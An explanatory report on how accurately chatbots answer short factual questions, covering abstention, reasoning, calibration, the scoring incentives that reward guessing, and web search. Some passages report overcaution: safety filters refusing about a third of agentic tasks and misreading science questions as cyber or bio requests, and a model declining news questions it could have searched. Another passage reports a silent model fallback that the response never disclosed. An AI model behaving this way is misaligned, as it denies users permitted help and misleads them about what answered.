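Training also affects how often a model declines to answer. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite both had an accuracy of 10.2%, but Flash Lite gave more than twice as many wrong answers. If accuracy is a fair guide to what they know, the difference comes mainly from how their developers trained them to handle doubt. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano declined to answer more than half the questions, which limited their accuracy but prevented many wrong answers.

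Newer information in the training data explains little of the progress on these tests. Every SimpleQA answer was available by the end of 2023, and Jackson and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the original AA-Omniscience questions depended on information that first appeared in 2025. Newer models could still have improved by training on more text about older facts, or on a better selection of that text. Companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to separate these effects from the effect of model size.

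### Reasoning effort

Reasoning before answering helps most when the model has stored the fact but can't recall it immediately. Calderon and colleagues tested this on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they first gave it a passage like the one where the fact would normally appear and had it fill in the missing part. They then asked about the fact in several ways, with and without reasoning.

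Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% without reasoning, but only 11–12% with it. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had stored but couldn't recall directly, but only 5–15% of those it had not stored, sometimes through an educated guess.

This may explain an odd result from 2024. Among OpenAI's large models, o1-preview, which reasoned before answering, scored 42.7% on SimpleQA, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. But the small reasoning model o1-mini scored 8.1%, no better than GPT-4o mini's 8.6%. If the small models had never stored most of the answers, reasoning could not have helped much. The comparison is imperfect because o1-mini declined to answer 28.5% of the questions, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o mini.

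Most of the benefit seems to come from doing some reasoning, with little added by doing as much as possible. On AA-Omniscience version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% at its highest effort level and 67% at the level below. Claude Opus 5.5 reaches 66% at its second-highest level and no higher at its highest, according to Artificial Analysis. Users may lose many more correct answers by choosing a quick mode without reasoning than by choosing "high" instead of "max".

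### When a newer version scores lower

On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5 answered 50.9% of the questions correctly and OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 answered 51.6%. The difference is far too small to show that GPT-5 knew less. But GPT-5 declined about 5% of the questions, while o3 declined fewer than 1%, and GPT-5's share of wrong answers was four percentage points lower.

The smaller models changed much more. OpenAI's o4-mini, from April 2025, answered 23.0% of the questions correctly and 73.5% wrongly. GPT-5 Mini, from that August, answered fewer correctly (17.3%) but also far fewer wrongly (23.1%), which made it the better model for anyone who relies on the answers without checking them.

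GPT-5.1 had a larger drop on SimpleQA Verified but did better than GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience. *Gemini 3 model card leaked* (2025), a transcription of Google's results for Gemini 3 Pro and other models, lists GPT-5.1 at 34.9% on SimpleQA Verified, 16 points below GPT-5 in the earlier tests by Haas's team. On AA-Omniscience, no model had an accuracy above 39%, and GPT-5.1's net score was positive, so it must have answered fewer than 39% of the questions wrongly, compared with about 49% for GPT-5. If GPT-5.1 declined to answer more often, that would explain both results. Google may also have tested it at a different effort level.

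Declining to answer can greatly lower a model's score. When Epoch AI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the SimpleQA Verified questions without extra instructions, it declined 64% of them, so its accuracy could not have been above 36%. Google measured its accuracy at 29.3%. If it declined at a similar rate in Google's test, it was right on about four in five of the questions it attempted. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2% of Epoch AI's questions. A ranking by accuracy therefore partly measures willingness to guess. When Epoch AI retested some models with an instruction to guess, the average share of questions they declined fell from 15% to under 1%.

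Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer AA-Omniscience questions than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error, so the test gives no good evidence that the newer version is more reliable overall.

A newer model sometimes belongs to a cheaper tier, which makes its release date a poor guide to its accuracy. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5, which came out after Claude Fable 5 and costs less, is more prone to hallucination. Opus 5 did not replace Fable 5 at the top of Anthropic's range.

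### Why users often don't know which version answered

These differences matter to ordinary users because a chat product can switch models without making it obvious. When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, OpenAI moved free users to GPT-5 Mini after they reached a usage limit. On questions like those in SimpleQA Verified, without search, that switch would lower the share of correct answers from 51% to 17%.

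Safety filters can also change which model answers. Claude Fable 5's filters check for requests about dangerous subjects and can pass them to another model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, and that its filters misclassified science questions as requests about cybersecurity or biology. Claude Opus 4.8 then took over partway through. A separate log recorded the switch, but the response did not mention it. The testers had to report tasks that Fable 5 completed alone separately from those where Opus 4.8 had helped.

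Most simple questions shouldn't trigger these filters, but a question about a virus or a toxin might. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, it substituted Opus 4.8 on blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 on blocked biology requests. Artificial Analysis labels its Fable 5.1 results "default fallback", so the 68% accuracy appears to include answers from any substitutes. That is closer to what users get than the accuracy of Fable 5.1 alone.

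Updates can change the answer even if the user's plan and settings stay the same. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash with dates between May 19 and September 2, 2026. Someone who remembers only that "Gemini Flash" got a question wrong that summer could have used any of the four. Google has also changed the model behind AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, without changing the feature's name.

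Programmers can avoid some of this by requesting a dated snapshot. Haas and colleagues, for example, used gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, the April 14, 2025 release of GPT-4.1, as their grader. Other researchers can request the same release as long as OpenAI keeps it available.

The best-known early study of changes in ChatGPT is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at a time when many users suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse. In the most striking result from the paper's first version, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months.

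The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor soon pointed out that every number in the test was prime. They argued that the March snapshot nearly always answered "prime" and the June snapshot nearly always answered "not prime", whatever the number, so GPT-4 had changed its usual guess rather than lost an ability. They had a similar objection to the programming test, where the June snapshot did worse largely because it added formatting marks that stopped the testers' software from running its code.

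Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added numbers that were not prime. On this new set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, about the same as guessing. The drop was much smaller than the original one but still large, and they attributed part of it to the June snapshot being less likely to work through the problem step by step when told to. The study showed that a model's behavior could change greatly while its name stayed the same, but it was weak evidence that GPT-4 had become less capable in general. It also didn't include a test of short factual questions like SimpleQA. People who used GPT-4 only in the chat window could not have run the comparison, because they couldn't go back to the March version.

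## Why does a model state a wrong answer when it could say it does not know?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, argue that training leaves models prone to errors on rare facts, and that the usual way of scoring tests then rewards models for guessing. Their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026), gives an example from November 2025, when researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none declined to answer.

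### Why rare facts cause errors

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. The text isn't labeled to show which statements are true. A well-trained model rarely misspells a word, because spelling follows patterns that recur in millions of sentences. But no pattern lets it work out a stranger's birthday if the text never mentions it. The model still produces a date, because it has learned that one usually comes after "was born on".

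Kalai and colleagues turn this idea into a lower bound on errors. They start with an easier task, which is to sort statements into true and false when half are true statements from the training text and half are random false ones. Any language model can do this if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. They prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

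where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of false ones, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training data. For birthdays V/E is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, and pretraining tends to make δ small. A model that can't tell someone's real birthday from other dates will therefore write wrong birthdays, even if every sentence it learned from was true.

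The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives an estimate of how often a model will make these errors. Suppose the text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. With so many single mentions, the text probably leaves out many other people's birthdays. About 20% of further birthdays from the same source would be new to the model, according to a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model should then get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear many times, so their minimum error rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

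Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found a similar relationship in simulations, where hallucination rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples halved hallucination in some cases but increased the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the data. This fits the formula, which allows a lower error rate when that mismatch, δ, is larger.

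The bound applies to a model straight after pretraining, in a simplified setting where each fact is random and has one correct wording. A finished chatbot can avoid these errors by declining to answer. Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce such errors, so there must be another reason why so many remain.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests score only accuracy, so a model scores higher on average by guessing than by declining to answer. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns an average of 0.2 points, while "I don't know" earns none. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and model versions, so they may end up favoring models that guess.

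A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and declining earns 0, a guess with probability q of being right earns on average

q − L × (1 − q),

which is above zero only when q is greater than L/(1 + L). To make guessing worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the tester sets the penalty at t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 50% this is 1 point, for 75% it is 3, and for 90% it is 9. The table shows the average score from guessing.

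| Chance the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem with o4-mini and GPT-5 Mini, whose results on the full SimpleQA resemble those on SimpleQA Verified. GPT-5 Mini answered fewer questions correctly (16.0%, against 20.6% for o4-mini) but also gave far fewer wrong answers (20.8%, against 76.8%). OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about an earlier version of their paper, gives somewhat different figures from another run but shows the same pattern.

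When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would count and that they should guess, the share of questions GPT-5 Mini answered correctly rose to 21.8%, just ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, and the share it answered wrongly rose to 76.7%. GPT-5 Mini answered about 62 percentage points more of the questions than before, but its correct answers rose by only about 6 points. Roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so it would have got most of the questions it had been declining wrong.

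Kalai and colleagues also tested whether judging a model by accuracy would discourage a developer from adopting a simple safeguard. The model answered each question twice, checked whether the answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. With GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to 14%, but accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. With Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% and accuracy from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard in both cases. When each wrong answer lost 1 point, both models scored higher with the safeguard.

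The paper proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and decline when the penalty is high. Under these "open rubrics", the safeguard raised the scores of all four models tested, whatever the penalty. The result for a penalty of zero is less impressive than it sounds, because there the researchers replaced the safeguard with a step that chose the better of the two answers, which would be expected to raise scores.

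### Facts that a model has stored but can't retrieve

A model can also give a wrong answer about a fact it has stored. Calderon and colleagues use the example of the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may correctly say where Oasis first played, but name the wrong band when asked who played their first gig at the Boardwalk. Better training data would help if the fact were missing, but if the model has stored it, the developer needs to make it easier to retrieve.

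Calderon and colleagues counted a stored fact as known only if the model usually answered all four of their questions about it correctly, including two that reversed the order of the original passage, as in the Boardwalk example. A model that could answer three of the four still counted as failing to recall the fact, so someone who asks a single question will run into these failures less often than the study found.

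Even so, there is good evidence that models fail to recall facts they have stored. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the original passage, and 74% when the question reversed it. When questions came with several possible answers, the reversed ones were no harder for most models, so the models could recognize a connection that they couldn't produce unaided. More than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors on the test were failures of recall.

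These results don't contradict Kalai and colleagues' argument about rare facts, which applies better to details from obituaries or the minutes of town meetings than to facts from Wikipedia. Wikipedia facts often appear in many other places, so few are likely to occur only once in the training text. Since Wikipedia is a source for most SimpleQA questions, the leading models' errors on that test probably come more often from failing to recall a stored fact than from never having stored it.

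### How reasoning helps recall

Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning before answering helps models recover many stored facts, and that it helps most with reversed questions and obscure facts. With reasoning, GPT-5's gap between ordinary and reversed questions shrank from 9 points to 2. The improvement is surprising because the questions don't need to be worked out in steps.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning improves accuracy, using models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. In one experiment, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 20.6% without reasoning, 26.2% with this filler and 27.9% with normal reasoning. Most of the improvement in a single answer therefore seems to have come from the extra computation, regardless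 of the words. A single "Let me think." helped less, and accuracy began to fall when the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

The content of the reasoning matters too, particularly for whether a model finds the answer in any of many attempts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that Gemini had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. The model did better with these facts than with filler of similar length. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, it gave a wrong name without reasoning but the right one after listing the earlier kings.

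But the model may invent some of these intermediate facts. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the reasoning texts with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Part of this gap exists because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers. When the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

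Reasoning models may also be able to recall more facts than they currently do. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that four reasoning models did not answer factual questions as well as they could by default, though training could improve their recall. Developers have mostly trained models to reason about mathematics and programming, which takes quite different reasoning from recalling facts such as the names of Nepalese kings.

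### Does a model's confidence match its accuracy?

To decline at the right moments, a model needs a reasonable estimate of its chance of being right. Researchers call a model well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. Models often start out fairly well calibrated in the probabilities they give to text. In a talk called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, argues that later training destroys this calibration by treating "I don't know" as no better than an error.

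Models, like people, tend to state too much confidence on hard questions and too little on easy ones. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on several kinds of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on difficult logic problems but underconfident on easier science trivia.

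Newer models vary widely in how well their stated confidence matches whether they are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A model that is 90% confident scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. A model that guessed at random among four options and always stated 25% confidence would score about 0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the random-guessing score, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, did worst, with 0.367.

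A model's average confidence can match its accuracy without showing which answers are wrong. In a chart-reading quiz in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged 98%, and 97% of its answers were right. That is almost perfect calibration on average, but if its confidence was 98% for every answer, it would give no clue to which 3% were wrong. Claude Fable 5 was just as accurate, but its stated confidence averaged 89%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's averaged 98%, but 84% of its answers were right.

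Models can still be very overconfident on much harder problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to resolve 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its estimated chance of success averaged 62%, but it succeeded on 10%.

Unlike these tests, the open-rubric experiment used short factual questions without answer choices. Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 to answer only if they were more than 75% sure. All four had negative scores under the matching penalty, which means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right. Their scores were also negative at the 90% threshold. In almost every case, the models declined more often as the threshold rose, so they had some sense of their uncertainty, but not enough to reach the required accuracy.

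### Objections to the incentive account

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that better scoring can't solve the problem because hallucination is part of how language models work. It claims that a model contains only associations between tokens and has no mechanism for detecting when a plausible sentence is false. OpenAI had already rejected the general claim that hallucinations are inevitable in its post, because a model can decline when it is uncertain. The evidence mostly supports OpenAI. When allowed to decline, GPT-5 Mini declined most of the questions that it got wrong when told to guess. It could hardly have done this without some usable signal of uncertainty. Still, training may never remove every confident error.

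OpenAI disagrees with those who expect the problem to disappear as models become more accurate. It argues that a model will always need to be able to decline, however capable it is, because some questions have no available answer. This is a good argument for chatbots in general, but it matters less for tests like SimpleQA, where every question has a documented answer.

Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports a commercial objection that is harder to dismiss. Xing, a critic of the paper, argues that users want confident answers to any question and that companies have business reasons to provide them. Caution can also cost companies more, because the safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested requires two answers and a comparison, while an ordinary reply requires one answer. They don't directly address the business argument, but they acknowledge that users rarely say how certain an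 answer must be, which makes ordinary tests more realistic than open rubrics in that respect.

The weakest part of the account is the claim that leaderboards cause models to guess. The safeguard experiment shows that a more cautious model would score lower on accuracy, but not that any company rejected one for this reason. OpenAI released GPT-5 Mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA. The lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, which penalizes wrong answers, also fell sharply within a year. If developers were responding to that test, a single prominent benchmark with a penalty may have more influence than OpenAI expected when it argued that a few hallucination tests can't outweigh hundreds that reward guessing.

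## How much does web search improve the first answer, and when does a chatbot use it?

Web search helps most with recent and obscure facts. When researchers tested the same model on the same questions with and without search, search often raised accuracy by 20 to 40 percentage points, though on some tests it made little difference. Users get this benefit only if the chatbot searches, and products differ greatly in how often they do.

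### What happens during a search

A model can reach the web only through the product's software. The model writes a search request, and the software sends it to a search engine and adds the results to the text the model is working from.

The model first decides whether to search, then writes a query and reads the snippets, the short extracts in the list of results. It may also open some of the pages, and it can search again before answering. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) describes a chatbot that had to check whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal on August 8, 2026. It searched PayPal's website for Chriss's name and the word "leadership", got 18 results, opened none of them and replied that he was. But Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. The query may have made the mistake more likely, since searching for Chriss's name favors pages that mention him, including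 old ones.

*Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, which describes a February 2026 test on BBC News stories, points out that a mistake at one step usually carries through to the answer. For example, a model is more likely to get a fact wrong if none of the pages it retrieves contains that fact.

Whether a model opens any of the pages it finds depends partly on the search tool. Walters and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna, using OpenAI's own search, opened no page in 53.6% of the cases where it searched. When they gave it their own search tool and a fixed list of ten results per question, this fell to 9.9%. For other models given the same lists, the figure ranged from 2.6% to 76.0%.

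The first search seems to bring most of the benefit. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) allowed OpenAI's o4-mini up to 19 rounds of searching per question. Its accuracy rose sharply with the first round, peaked at about seven and then leveled off.

### Memory and search scores in FACTS

Google's FACTS benchmark includes one test in which models answer from memory and another in which they use search. In the search test, every model uses the same search engine, Brave, so that differences in scores come from the models. The table gives results for five of the 15 models in *The FACTS Leaderboard*.

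| Model | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with search | Average searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 4.0 |

The two accuracy columns come from tests with different questions, so subtracting one from the other doesn't measure the gain from search. One question in the memory test is who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. To answer one in the search test, the model has to identify three Olympic boxers, find their birth years and add them up. Google also removed from the search test every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search. The subtraction therefore probably understates how much search would help with questions that need only one fact, like the harmonica one.

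Google tested the Gemini models available at the time on one group of questions, each linking two facts. The models scored 30% without search and 38% with it.

The table shows that models with very different scores from memory can get similar scores with search. Gemini 3 Pro was 46 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 from memory but only 11 points ahead with search. A model that recalls many facts is also not necessarily good at looking them up. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second of the 15 models from memory but 13th with search, behind GPT-5 Mini. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led both tests in March 2026, with 78.9% from memory and 85.6% with search, according to Doroshenko.

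### The same questions with and without search

Web search can improve accuracy greatly when a fact has changed since the model was trained. Walters and colleagues collected 225 such facts, including footballers' clubs and company figures. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 23% of the open questions correctly from memory. With OpenAI's search, it answered 93.5% correctly, excluding questions it declined. They also had Luna and several open models judge whether statements were true, and search raised the models' accuracy by 27 to 42 points.

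Other researchers have made similar comparisons with different kinds of questions. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) covers fast-changing subjects, and *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) uses French trivia. Xie and colleagues took questions from several existing tests, including SimpleQA. Artificial Analysis (2026) averaged three scores, one from 600 AA-Omniscience questions and two from tests that need longer searches.

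| Questions | Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-changing subjects | GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| French trivia | Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 79% |
| French trivia | Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 63% |
| Answerable questions from existing tests | Average of nine older models | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| AA-Omniscience and two longer search tests | GPT-5.6 Luna | 33 | 65–75 |

The two models in the trivia test used the same search tool, but Qwen gained 32 points and Llama only 12. A likely reason is that Qwen, the newer model, writes better queries.

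The search engine also affects accuracy. GPT-5.6 Luna's score in the last row depended on which company's search service it used. GPT-5.4 scored 70.1% with OpenAI's search but only 41.0% and 36.1% with two other search tools, both below the 48.6% it scored without search. Poor search results can evidently lead a model to get a question wrong that it would have answered correctly from memory.

Search improves accuracy less when a model can't look up the answer directly. On *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a broad test of expert knowledge, it raised the scores of five leading models by 1.5 to 5.2 points. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) found in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* that turning on search lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by up to 8 points on multiple-choice questions about social bias and safety. Few of those questions resemble a request for a date or a name,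 so that result is weak evidence about how search affects answers to simple factual questions.

Web search can also make a model less likely to decline to answer. Xie and colleagues included questions with no answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. On average, the models correctly declined 54.7% of these without search but only 47.7% with it.

People with a search engine can still do better than models with one. In *CIVI* (2026), a test of 4,097 questions about civic information, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of ten models with search, at 78.3%. Five people with no time limit each answered the same 150 of these questions and averaged 92.7%. Gemini scored 77.3% on those 150.

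### When the web is full of outdated answers

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested whether search still helps when wrong answers are easy to find online. Epstein, a general practitioner in Australia, wrote 142 questions about the rules doctors there must follow, such as which vaccines the government funds for which patients. These rules change often and differ between countries.

In July 2026, Epstein ran ten models on the questions with live web search. Every model improved, and their scores ranged from 84% to 95%. The models also improved on subjects where the easiest answer to find was an old rule or a foreign one, although Epstein had expected search to hurt their scores there.

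The scores without search are harder to compare because Epstein later changed some of the questions and the scoring. Under the later scoring, the same ten models scored between 51.5% and 82.2% without search, so the weakest of them probably gained at least 30 points from search.

The errors models make from memory help to explain the gain. Epstein could trace the source of 153 wrong answers. In 66% of them, the model gave an Australian rule that was no longer in force, and in 22% it gave another country's rule. The other 12% matched no rule. A current Australian web page can correct an outdated or foreign rule, provided the model finds the page and relies on it over its memory.

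Epstein did not repeat the search experiment with later models, and nobody else has reviewed the answer key. The questions also cover precise rules that have official sources, so subjects with misleading results online may be harder.

### How accurate are Google's AI Overviews?

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google shows above its ordinary search results. The New York Times asked Oumi, a startup that makes tools for building AI models, to test them on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), The Star's reprint of the Times article, reports that the overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when Gemini 2 was answering the most complex questions, and 91% in February 2026, after Google had upgraded to Gemini 3.

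Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% from memory on SimpleQA Verified, so search seems to add almost 20 points. This comparison is rough because the two question sets differ and The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* suggests that the overviews probably used a less capable version of Gemini 3.

Oumi's software entered each question into Google, took a screenshot of the overview and copied the passages it cited. GPT-5 compared the overview's answer with SimpleQA's answer key. Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked whether the cited passages supported each sentence of the overview. Oumi's staff then reviewed a small sample of these judgments to estimate how often the two models were wrong.

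In the second round, only 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. The overviews were more accurate with Gemini 3 than with Gemini 2, but they were also harder to check, because the share of correct ones without full support rose from 37% to 56%.

An overview counted toward the 39% only if every sentence in it had support, including sentences about something the user hadn't asked, so the other 61% did not necessarily give wrong answers. Oumi found support for 67% of individual claims. It checked only the passages that Google's links pointed to, although Gemini may have used other parts of those pages or sources that Google didn't show. The 39% is therefore a better measure of how often a user could confirm the whole overview from those passages than of how often the overview was reliable.

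Some answers were wrong even though a relevant page was among the sources. Google's AI Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The museum opened on May 11, 1986, and the Wikipedia page that the overview cited gave both years. In another case, the overview said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but it linked to the organization's website, which lists him as a member.

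Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said the study had "serious holes". Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and that its questions are not what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three points of their scores on SimpleQA Verified, Google's corrected version.

Oumi's reply doesn't rule out that mistakes in the original answer key matter. Haas and colleagues' corrections raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, but removing easy questions then lowered it, so the overall scores could be similar either way. If 3% of the key's answers are wrong, as OpenAI estimates, those mistakes could account for up to a third of the 9% of overviews that Oumi counted as wrong. But they would affect both rounds about equally, so they don't explain the improvement from 85% to 91%.

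Google is right that SimpleQA questions are harder than most searches, and not every search produces an overview. The article nonetheless applies the 9% error rate to all of Google's roughly 5 trillion searches a year when it claims that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour.

The Decoder points out that the study did not test whether people would have found more correct answers in the ordinary search results. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) compared search results with AI answers for questions in Chinese, using a simulated "lazy" user to read the search results. With unclear answers counted as wrong, search engines were right 62–72% of the time, AI Overviews 56–61% and language models 34–55%. Most of the difference came from how often the systems gave a definite answer. When they did, each of the nine was right 73–79%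 of the time.

### When does a chatbot decide to search?

Searching takes time and money, so most products let the model decide when to do it. In Artificial Analysis' test, GPT-5.6 Luna took about 14 seconds per task without search and between 15 and 55 seconds with it. The cost rose from about 0.3 cents per task to between 6 and 19 cents. Those tasks were harder than most everyday questions, but a model doesn't need even one search to name the capital of France.

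*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested how well five products make this decision, using 400 multiple-choice questions. Half were on common knowledge, such as which international agreement regulates the arms trade. The other half were about news from November 17 and 18, 2025, which the models should not have seen in training. One of these asked which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Every question included an option to say there was not enough information.

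The table shows the three products for which the researchers had plausible counts of searches. They could not tell when Gemini 2.5 Flash had searched, and had doubts about their results for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Product | Searched on common knowledge | Searched on recent news | News accuracy, search unavailable | News accuracy, search available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 1% | 92% | 37% | 83% |
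| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 90% | 24% | 83% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 20% | 39% | 42% |

GPT-5 Mini and Grok 4 Fast nearly always searched when they needed to and almost never when they didn't. Mistral Small gained little from a search tool because it rarely searched. When it did search, it was right on 38 of 39 questions. On the 152 news questions where it didn't search, it chose "not enough information" 90 times, even though it could have searched.

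The wording of a question seems to affect whether a chatbot searches the web. About 58% of the news questions signaled that they were about current events, for example with a year or the word "recent". GPT-5 Mini searched on 98% of these and 82% of the other news questions. Grok 4 Fast searched on 99% and 77%, and Mistral Small on 34% and 2%. The researchers did not test the same questions with and without these words, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Still, if a user asks about a recent change without saying that it is recent, the chatbot may be more likely to answer without searching.

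These results are a poor guide to the exact search rates of today's chatbots. Newer models have replaced all five, and the researchers ran each question only once per setting, so they couldn't measure whether a product would search consistently when asked the same question again. They also told the models to search only for current information or obscure facts, except for GPT-5 Mini, which didn't get this instruction because of a coding mistake. Walters and colleagues cite a study by Kale (2026), in which four models from two families searched on 88–94% of the questions that required a search.

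### What other tools add

Some short questions require counting or arithmetic, which models can get wrong even when they have all the information they need. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), small open models counted letters with about 33% accuracy, no better than random guessing, and some answered "1" almost every time. Larger models can count much further. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.6 counts reliably up to about 320 to 424 repeated items, depending on the list.

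A one-line program can count any of these correctly, and many chatbots can write such a program, run it and use the result in their answer. For the question about the boxers' birth years, a chatbot could use search to find the three years and code to add them. Neither of the counting studies measured how much code would help, but code should remove nearly all counting errors if the model uses it and writes the program correctly.

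A model also has no clock, so the product or the user has to supply the date. Without it, the model may treat the end of its training data as the present. Claude 3.5 Haiku may have made this mistake in Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test. It declined to answer 79 news questions after apparently searching, and in 31 of those cases it described a date as "future" or "fictional". The researchers suspected that the search results had not reached the final step, so a missing date may not have been the only cause. Supplying the date doesn't guarantee a current answer. The question about PayPal's CEO included the date, and the chatbot still named the previous CEO.

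Supplying the relevant text helps much more than search does. Epstein also gave 28 models the exact rule along with each question. The models scored between 51.5% and 92.7% from memory, but with the rule, every model answered at least 90% of the comparable questions correctly. On one question about a recently changed vaccine recommendation, all 28 were wrong from memory, and 25 gave the earlier Australian rule. All 28 were right when the prompt included the current rule. Search rarely works this well, because the model first has to find the right passage among many.

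## Why do chatbots that search the web still get facts wrong?

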